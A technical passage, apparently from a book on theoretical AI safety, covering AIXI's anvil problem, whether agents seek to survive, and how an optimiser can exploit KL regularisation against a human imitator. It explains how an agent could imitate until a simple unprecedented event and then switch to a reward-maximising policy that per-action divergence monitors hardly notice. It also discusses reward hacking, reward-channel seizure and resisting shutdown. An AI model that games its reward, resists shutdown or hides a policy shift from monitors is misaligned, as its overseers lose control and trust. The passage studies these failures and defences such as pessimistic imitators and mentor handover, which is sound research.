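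So far, the agent's death has been something the environment does to it. A real agent runs on a computer, and damage to that computer can change how the agent chooses its actions. AIXI's equations leave this out because no environment program can alter the procedure that selects the actions.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this arrangement in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller. He has to work out which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself. But an embedded agent is part of the world it acts in. The anvil problem is the worry that a robot controlled by AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happened.

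AIXI can consider a program in which reward stops forever after the anvil falls, but it has difficulty finding a reason to believe that program. It may have seen anvils crush other computers, but it has no hypothesis under which its own choices come from a computer, so it can't infer that an anvil would crush it too. Until the anvil falls, "the anvil ends all reward" and "the anvil makes a loud noise" may fit its experience equally well, and their relative odds depend on its prior.

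Partial damage causes a subtler error. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and a certain injury would make the robot press buttons at random. After the injury, its average reward would be 0.5 per step. But AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, so it may still expect a reward of 1 per step and have no reason to avoid the injury. It may not correct this error after the injury either. If the history records the wrong button as the agent's action, AIXI can't tell that it didn't choose that button.

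Wyeth thinks that critics have overstated the problem, and he has proposed a small repair. Under the usual definition, the agent treats its earlier bad moves as if someone else had briefly been in control, so it does not take them as evidence about how its environment works. In Wyeth's version, the agent ignores the recorded actions. It uses its past observations and rewards to recalculate what it would have chosen at each step, then compares those choices with what it saw its body do.

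Suppose engineers harmlessly tamper with the hardware, so that the robot's arm sometimes goes left when the recalculated choice was to go right. The agent can explain this only by some rule in the environment that changes its actions. If it knows a good deal of physics, the shortest such rule may be that interfering with this computer changes what the arm does. It can then infer that an anvil dropped on the computer would interfere with it permanently.

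Wyeth proves that when something corrupts this agent's actions, the agent receives the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary AIXI would in an environment that includes the corruption. AIXI can learn about the corruption as it would any other part of its environment, as long as the corruption is computable. The argument that the agent would then learn to avoid anvils is informal, and it requires engineers to tamper with the robot harmlessly before they give it the means to hurt itself. Wyeth also points out that a real system would only approximate AIXI. As it received more computing power, it might mistake its own earlier errors for corruption and conclude that it should acquire even more. He could not prove whether this would happen.

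According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself, since people believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Designers could give a robot a similar signal by connecting damage sensors to its reward. That would protect it from injuries the sensors can detect beforehand, but it wouldn't teach the robot where its choices come from. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox accepts that the missing self-model may be just a detail that an abstraction has to omit, but thinks anyone working on future general AI must understand self-analysis and self-modification.

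### What happens when AIXI predicts its own actions

The most direct way to model an agent as part of the world is to treat its actions as data to be predicted. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the result joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, and chooses actions using the resulting predictions. Its own actions count as evidence about the world, because programs that predicted them well gain weight.

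Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter considered it in a simple environment where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. The total loss of ordinary AIXI's mixture stays bounded in this environment, by dominance, whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI's total loss grows without limit on some sequence of actions, and the agent never reliably learns that its reward equals its action.

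Missing probability causes this failure. If we normalise the mixture, it learns to predict every deterministic environment whatever the actions are. So on the bad sequence, the original mixture keeps giving substantial probability to there being no reward at all, rather than to a wrong reward. If we interpret that as death, the agent would keep expecting to die even though its environment cannot hurt it.

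The theorem is weaker than a proof that joint AIXI fails, because an adversary chooses the actions and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about its actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments, or whether normalisation also works when the environment is noisy.

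They are more enthusiastic about reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed in 2015. It relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. The oracle allows the agent to consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents as powerful as itself. An algorithm can approximate at least one such oracle, revising its answers until they eventually settle. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

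*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work. Its agents form hypotheses about whole universes, each specifying both the agent's policy and its environment. An agent therefore has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. When several such agents meet, each has to predict agents that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that remains consistent despite this apparent circularity, and whose hypotheses include universes containing agents like itself. Its predictions then converge to the truth.

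A universal prior provably never treats an agent and its environment as independent. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits and the environment contains a near copy of it. Separate descriptions would take about 2,000 bits, but a joint description can reuse the first program and take little more than 1,000. The prior therefore favours universes in which other things resemble the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, an agent with this prior treats its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

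Meulemans and colleagues designed the framework mainly to explain how agents predict one another, but it also meets a requirement of the anvil problem by allowing a hypothesis to include the rule "after this injury, I press buttons at random". An agent that uses predictions of its own behaviour to value the future could then value the injured future at 0.5 per step instead of 1. It would still need evidence for that hypothesis, or a prior that favours it. Damage to other machines could provide such evidence, because the agent resembles them.

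### Do capable agents seek to survive?

The informal claim that an agent will protect itself holds for AIXI when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects positive future reward, and it knows what would end that reward. The argument that an agent will defend its reward channel against people also uses rewards between 0 and 1, and shutdown is the worst outcome for that agent.

On other scales the claim can be false. A delivery robot that loses a point at every time step should prefer to be switched off if it has no more deliveries to make and counts being switched off as 0. An agent with strictly negative rewards seeks death however intelligent it is. Greater capability makes an agent better at recognising threats and acting on whichever preference it has, but it doesn't determine whether the agent wants to survive.

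AIXI may be too confident that it will survive a danger it has often survived before, and it may not understand that its survival depends on its computer. Either mistake could destroy even an agent that values every further step of its life. Anyone who predicts that a particular system will resist shutdown should therefore say what the system expects to happen after shutdown, and how much it values that compared with continuing to run.

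## Does keeping an optimiser close to human behaviour keep it safe?

The arguments about tampering and survival concern an agent that is free to do whatever earns the most reward. Developers of language models have often restricted that freedom. They train a network to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for departing from what the original network would have written. People rarely try to seize control of a reward channel, so the hope is that a system that stays close to human behaviour won't try either.

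In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that penalising an advanced agent for departing from human behaviour is an unreliable protection if the penalty measures closeness to a Bayesian imitation of people. A careful imitator never quite rules out strange behaviour in a new situation, and an optimiser can exploit this.

### How KL regularisation works

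In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The reward model has errors, which the language model can learn to exploit. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a base policy $\beta$, often the language model as it was before this stage of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective. With $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, it is

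$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\beta(y)}$$

KL regularisation penalises a new policy for diverging from a base policy. Suppose the base policy gives a certain response with probability 1/1,000 and the new policy always gives it. The divergence is $\log_2 1{,}000$, which is about 10 bits or 6.9 nats (one bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats). Over a long conversation or lifetime, the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each action. Instead of subtracting a penalty, developers can set a budget, an upper limit on the total.

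The order of the two policies matters because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$ averages over what the new policy $\pi$ does. It is large if $\pi$ often does something that $\beta$ hardly ever does, but it can stay small if $\pi$ merely stops doing some of the things that $\beta$ does.

If the base policy were a trusted person, no finite budget would let the agent do anything that person would never do. Disasters that the person would cause only rarely are harder to prevent. If the person would cause a disaster with probability one in a billion, a lifetime budget of 0.2 nats lets the agent raise that probability to about 1.3 per cent. A budget of 2 nats lets it reach about 11 per cent, and 21 nats is enough to make the disaster certain. The budget therefore has to be small even if the base policy is a trusted person.

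Other measures of closeness can be much worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could cause a disaster 1 per cent of the time even if the person never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

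### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to a person

In practice the base policy $\beta$ is a model that has learned to predict people. If $\tau$ is the trusted person's policy, training the model on log-loss makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$ small, so the model rarely gives a low probability to what the person actually does. KL regularisation then makes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$ small, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Neither of these limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$, the agent's divergence from the person.

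The proof represents each policy as a coin. Suppose heads means pressing a dangerous button. The person never presses it, so their policy $\tau$ always lands tails. The imitator $\beta$ gives heads a probability of 0.005, which makes it an excellent predictor of the person, with $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta) = -\ln 0.995 \approx 0.005$ nats. If the agent's policy $\pi$ copies the imitator exactly, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta) = 0$, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$ is infinite because the agent has a nonzero probability of pressing the button and the person has none.

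A copy of the imitator presses the button once in 200 tries, but an optimiser rewarded for heads can press it every time with a KL budget of $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats.

The imitator's reasoning in this example is sound. If its data show a person acting only in familiar situations, what the person would do in an unfamiliar one remains uncertain, and a good Bayesian should assign some probability to actions the person would in fact refuse to take. Those probabilities add very little to a predictor's error.

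### How an agent can wait for an unprecedented event

The coin example shows only that a gap is possible. The main theorem gives an upper bound on how much of its budget an agent needs to exploit such a gap when the imitator is Solomonoff induction.

Suppose trusted people chose all the actions up to some point, after which an agent takes over. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ predicts how the people would have continued. The agent maximises a utility function $U$, such as total reward, while keeping its KL divergence from $\xi$ over its lifetime within a budget. An unprecedented event $E$ is a condition on the history that has never held before, and $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a history after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

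The proof adds a clause to every model of the human, much like the clause about switching off the monitor in the invented example of hypotheses A and B.

1. Choose a target $v$ just below the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve. A program can search for a policy $\pi^*$ whose expected utility exceeds $v$.
2. For each model $\nu$ in the mixture, write a second model $\nu'$ that behaves exactly like $\nu$ until $E$ has happened, then follows $\pi^*$.
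3. The extra instructions take at most $\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$ bits, where $\xi(h)$ is the probability the mixture gave to the history $h$ and $d$ is a constant. The prior weight of $\nu'$ is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.
4. Until $E$ happens, $\nu$ and $\nu'$ make identical predictions, so no amount of human data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. The weights of all the original models add up to 1. When $E$ first happens, the modified models therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
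6. All the modified models now predict the actions of $\pi^*$. For every possible course of action, the mixture's probability is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability under $\pi^*$. The log-ratio is thus never more than $\Delta$ bits, whatever the agent goes on to observe, and neither is its average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\xi) \le \Delta \text{ bits} = \Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats} \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats}$$

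The 2024 version of the paper prints the bound as $\Delta/\log 2$, which is about $1.44\,\Delta$ nats with natural logarithms. The conversion should multiply by $\ln 2$ instead of dividing by it. The printed bound is therefore roughly twice what the proof gives, but it is still true because it is looser.

Most of the terms in $\Delta$ are small. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements, and adding up rewards takes a very short program. The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ may grow with the logarithm of the length of the history, even though the probability of a long history is minuscule. The search uses the number $v\,\xi(h)$ only as a stopping threshold, and the proof allows any convenient $v$ below the optimum. If the mixture gave the history a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, eleven binary digits would be enough to bring $v$ within 0.1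 per cent of the best achievable utility, and writing down the exponent would take another 30 bits and some overhead.

Suppose $\Delta$ is 300 bits, or 208 nats (an invented figure). Over a million actions after the event, that averages 0.0003 bits per action. Nearly all of the divergence occurs at the start. Once the agent has taken a few dozen actions that only $\pi^*$ would explain, the mixture predicts $\pi^*$ almost perfectly, so each further action adds very little. Anyone who monitors only the average divergence per action will hardly notice the change.

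If delay does not reduce its utility, the agent can also save its whole budget by imitating $\xi$ exactly until something simple and new happens. It can then switch to $\pi^*$, whether or not any human in the training data ever behaved that way.

Sampling directly from the imitator is much less dangerous. The modified models might hold only $2^{-300}$ of the weight, about 1 part in $10^{90}$, and a behaviour with that probability would almost certainly never turn up by chance. It becomes dangerous only when an optimiser selects it for its higher reward.

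The theorem does not show that near-maximal utility is harmful, which depends on other arguments, such as the one about seizing the reward channel. The theorem also does not cover budgets smaller than $\Delta$, and nobody has calculated $\Delta$ for a real system. If $\Delta$ is 300 bits (about 208 nats), a lifetime budget of 20 nats is far too small for this policy. But a budget of 20 nats per conversation adds up to 220 nats after eleven conversations, which exceeds $\Delta$ if the agent treats them all as parts of one life.

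### Why more human data hardly helps

In the theorem, more data help mainly by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, so developers may not be able to relax the budget just because an imitator with more data predicts people better. In Cohen and colleagues' comparison, the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month probably takes longer to describe than the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life.

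They prove that this effect is very weak. In the long run, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Consider the event "the history has reached step $T$". It is unprecedented when it happens, and about as complex as the number $T$. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten, have very short descriptions. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any program of up to $n$ bits can print. At every step before $B(n)$, the event "the history has reached step $B(n)$" still lies ahead, and its complexity is about $n$ bits or less. It follows from a theorem that Zvonkin and Levin published in 1970 that $B(n)$ eventually exceeds every computable function of $n$.

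An event at step $B(n)$ could come long after the agent's life ends. An event at the next power of two comes sooner, because the history reaches that step by the time it has doubled in length. After a million steps the next power of two is $2^{20}$, and after a trillion it is $2^{40}$. Writing the exponent 40 takes only about one more bit than writing 20, so a million times as much data adds about one bit to the event's complexity.

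A real network may not count its steps, but it still encounters other kinds of novelty. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

### An experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified base model plays the student and also serves as the teacher's base policy. A small sentiment classifier rates how positive each of the student's replies is, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives the rating as its reward. A conversation ends after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

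They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but could not find a good setting. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. So they built a network that cannot exceed a given KL budget over the whole conversation. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats (14 bits) and three with 20 nats (29 bits), then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

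The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to bring an empty reply from the student, which the classifier rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty messages also leave room for more turns and therefore more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few messages, after which the base model itself predicted more empty messages, so sending them used little of what remained. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for still more turns. With 10 nats, it did not have enough budget to change the spacing and only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation empty.

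GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the agent named first.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

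When the researchers doubled the conversation length but kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token halved. The share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

Cohen and colleagues think the agents had moved further from people than from the imitator. If an agent always shows some behaviour and stays within 10 nats of the people who produced the training data, at least one in $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ of those people's conversations must show it too. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that so many teachers repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you". This is a rough guess, because the 10-nat agent was not always silent. For the 20-nat agent the threshold is about one conversation in 485 million,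 which is hard to have any intuition about.

The experiment did not test the premise that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. Silence was probably optimal here, but that is not why it is simple. The agents also began their strategy at once, so the experiment did not test waiting for an unprecedented event. It does show that an optimiser can use a small budget to push a real language model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested also applying the penalty to high-level summaries of the text, since "teacher ignores student" may look odd in a summary even when each token looks normal. The commenter added that somebody would need to test whether such summaries get low probabilities.

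### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 paper describes all leading language models as KL-regularised, which is no longer accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, because the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge. They propose steering training towards solutions where small changes to the network have little effect on reward. This worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments, although they don't show that it avoids every region where the reward is wrong.

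The penalty can help when developers keep it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) credits it with significantly reducing reward hacking, though it also restricts what the model can learn. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), near-optimal results require starting with either a good enough base policy or a good enough reward function. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward itself.

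In *ARMOR* (2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics until its score on a separate set of competition problems was about to fall, then continued with penalties of different strengths for diverging from a base policy. Coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. The direction in which divergence is measured partly explains the failure, because a model can abandon most of its good solution methods and keep a few shortcuts while incurring only a small penalty. But the rewards came from checking answers, and the base policy was the model's own best version, so the failure has nothing to do with imitating people.

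The most precise recent result concerns the reward model's training data. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence $K$, then levels off or falls as the optimiser exploits the reward model's errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far an optimiser can usefully go if the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their simplified model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

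$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

so the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did in their experiments, raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6. Five hundred times as much data thus only about doubles the useful budget, leaving constants aside. The formula fitted their measurements well, though a large reward model stood in for human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

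Cohen and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain the decline Gao and his co-authors found. Aouad and colleagues explain it by the reward model's limited data alone, without any gap between a person and an imitator. Over-optimisation in current systems is therefore only weak evidence for the theorem's mechanism, even though in both lines of work much more data permits only a slightly larger budget.

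Rare but very large errors in the reward are a further problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, some policies under a KL penalty can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. Responses with an error above a million then have a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the base policy. An agent that gives them one time in a thousand and otherwise copies the base policy adds at least 1,000 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving the top $10^{-12}$ of responses equally often would add only about 0.007. A small KL limit therefore prevents this exploitation only if extreme errors are rare enough.

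### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL regularisation but replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it.

To decide which models are plausible, rank them by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, the first two models stay in. The third would need 0.097 and drops out, and so does the fourth. Call the set of remaining models $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$. The imitator's probability for action $a$ after history $h$ is

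$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h)$$

When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a mentor to choose the action.

Suppose a driving system reaches a flooded road. One plausible model of the human driver gives "stop" a probability of 0.7 and "drive on" 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The pessimistic imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, so it stops with probability 0.5, drives on with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining 0.2. Now add a third model with a clause of the kind used in the theorem, which predicts with certainty that the human will do something bizarre at the first flood. An ordinary mixture of the models would give the bizarre action some probability, which an optimiser could amplify, whereas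 the pessimistic imitator gives it none because the first two models give it none. The third model gives no probability to stopping or driving on, so the imitator is certain to ask for help.

The safety guarantee follows in one step. If the true model of the human, $\mu$, is in the set, the minimum can never exceed $\mu$'s probability for any action. Every log-ratio against $\nu_\alpha$ is then at least as large as the one against $\mu$, so

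$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$$

An agent that stays within a budget of $b$ nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within $b$ nats of the human, so it will never do anything the human would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set for ever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is its prior weight. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is $10^{-5}$, the chance that the true model ever drops out is at most 1 per cent.

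The drawback is that the agent sometimes cannot act on its own. When the plausible models disagree completely, every action would exceed any finite budget, so the designers have to let the agent choose no action, ideally with a mentor available to choose instead. The designers can assign zero utility to any history that ends because the agent chose no action, which gives it a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

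Requests become rarer with time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, the pessimistic imitator satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\mu)} + 12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking goes to zero. But with two actions and the values of $\alpha$ and $w(\mu)$ above, the bound on the sum is about $5 \times 10^{19}$, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any system will run. The proof also assumes the imitator acts alone, and an optimiser might seek out unfamiliar situations that require asking more often.

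A toy example did far better than the worst case. An imitator at an imaginary travel agency learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. It started with about half a million models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Pre-training can also help, because the true model may start with a much larger weight if the imitator first watches the human for a while.

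The guarantee requires the true model of the human to be among the hypotheses, which is doubtful for any practical set of models. The designers also have to estimate the true model's weight to choose $\alpha$. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) instead assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Ebtekar and Cohen apply a related caution directly to agents that maximise reward.

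Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it on a language model. An ensemble of networks might stand in for the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend using an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis about the human. They also expect the method to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent that must stay close to what a person might do cannot use every strategy available to a more intelligent agent.

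## Can an agent be made to avoid what it has never seen?

Two other designs let the agent maximise reward but make it cautious about anything unprecedented, without tying it to what a person might do. Designers cannot list every possible disaster in advance, but the disasters that worry them most have never happened in the agent's history. The agent can check whether something has happened before without knowing what a disaster is.

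A weak agent in a small world could take an action only if the mentor has already taken it in exactly the same situation. In a complex world, exactly the same situation almost never occurs twice, so an agent that followed this rule would hardly ever act. An agent in such a world needs a way to distinguish important novelty from the trivial novelty of every new moment.

### How to measure the novelty of a moment

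*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) gives the example of telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. "Take exit number $N$" needs about $\log_2 N$ bits, while "take the first exit after the first bridge" is equally short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver has to choose before she sees the bridge.

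The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment, without looking ahead. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction*.

Suppose a warehouse robot's log records for the first time that the street door is open (the figures here are invented). The program "halt when the street door is first recorded as open" halts at that moment and might take 15 bits. On another day the robot lifts its 7,319th box, which is just like the others. A program that halts then has to recognise a lifted box and count to 7,319, and specifying the number alone takes about 13 bits. For the billionth box, the number would take about 30 bits.

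A short stopping program marks a novel moment. It has read the whole history up to that moment without halting, so it must test for some simple feature that first appears at that moment. A familiar moment shares its simple features with earlier ones, so a program can pick it out only by counting.

Few moments are novel in this sense. There are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, and each halts at most once on a given history, so fewer than $2^n$ moments can have a stopping complexity below $n$. The measure produces some false positives. For example, step 1,048,576 has a very short description, $2^{20}$, even if nothing happens then.

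When an event $E$ first happens, the stopping complexity of that moment is at most $K(E)$ plus a constant, because a program can check for $E$ at every step and halt when $E$ occurs.

### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a reinforcement learner that judges each policy by its worst plausible outcome. In a comment on Cohen's forum post of the same title (2020), Rohin Shah relates the design to a common argument about AI risk, that a system might do something unexpected and bad in a situation nobody has seen before. One remedy is to detect new situations and respond with an action known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no separate detector, because it relies on its own uncertainty about the world.

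The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value among those models is highest. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, and $\beta$ is 0.95. The agent keeps the first three. A familiar route is worth 0.5 in all three, and a new shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third. An ordinary Bayesian agent would take the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.81 on average. The pessimistic agent compares the lowest values, 0.5 and 0, and takes the familiar route. With $\beta = 0.85$ it would keep only the first two models and take the shortcut.

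An agent like this never explores by itself, so a mentor explores for it. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value of the modelled mentor's policy in the modelled world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

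Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value in the long run is at least the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. They assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models, and that every true reward exceeds some fixed positive number.

Their safety theorem, like the theorem about imitators, uses a copy of a model with a clause added, but here the clause makes the agent safer.

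1. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\mu_E$ a copy that behaves identically until $E$ happens, then gives a reward of 0 for ever. The prior weight of $\mu_E$ is $c_E$ times that of $\mu$.
2. Until $E$ happens, the two make the same predictions, so this ratio never changes.
3. If the posterior weight of $\mu_E$ is more than $1 - \beta$, the agent must include it, because the other models together hold less than $\beta$.
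4. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses an action with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise hands over to the mentor.
5. An unlucky run of observations could still make the true model look implausible. But the chance that its posterior weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its prior weight is at most $1/c$. (Otherwise a gambler could expect to profit from fair bets.)

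The probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$ is therefore at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

If the extra clause takes 20 bits and the true environment takes 100, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $1 - \beta$ to be below about $10^{-38}$. The agent would have to consider nearly every model that fits its history. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a much higher weight on the true environment. If that weight reached 0.1, a $1-\beta$ of about one in a billion would be enough.

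### What worst-case reasoning does to reward tampering

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism also removes the reason to test the camera hypothesis. The earlier agent gave up 1 unit of reward by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera, which was worthwhile if its future was long enough. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses judges the test by the worse case, in which reward follows the screen. In that case the agent loses 1 unit and gains nothing, so the test isn't worthwhile however long its future is.

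This works only if the agent still considers the box hypothesis plausible. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as motivation and say it does not settle the matter.

### Can a pessimist do better than its mentor?

Extreme caution can make an agent useless. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which assuming the worst in every case did more harm than good. Their own agent can outperform its mentor, at least in a toy case where heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An agent with a tight KL budget would have to keep choosing tails almost as often as the mentor does.

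The argument that a pessimistic agent could do better than a person at harder tasks is only informal. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent ($\beta = 0.99$) should be able to use any pattern that is 99 per cent likely to be real, given what it has observed, and the argument assumes that people miss such patterns very often. But the safety theorem needs a $\beta$ much closer to 1, and an agent that ignores a pattern until the odds in its favour reach a billion to one has fewer opportunities to do better than a person.

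Cohen and colleagues later adapted the idea of taking a minimum over plausible models to build their pessimistic imitator.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen get similar caution with a simpler change. Their agent maximises ordinary expected value, but while true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its prior also allows a reward of $-L$ for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new can improve the agent's rewards only slightly, and under its prior could make them much worse.

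Suppose $L$ is a million, the agent expects a reward of 0.8 per step, and a new scheme might raise this to 1. The scheme gains at most 0.2 per step, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to a reward of $-L$ at every step from then on is below about one in five million.

At each step $t$ the agent follows this procedure, where $\gamma$ is its discount factor and values are scaled so that a constant reward $r$ has value $r$:

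1. If a mentor is in the middle of a scheduled turn, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise the agent calculates the highest value that any policy has under its mixture. If this is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
3. Separately, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, a mentor drawn at random begins a turn of $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps.
4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

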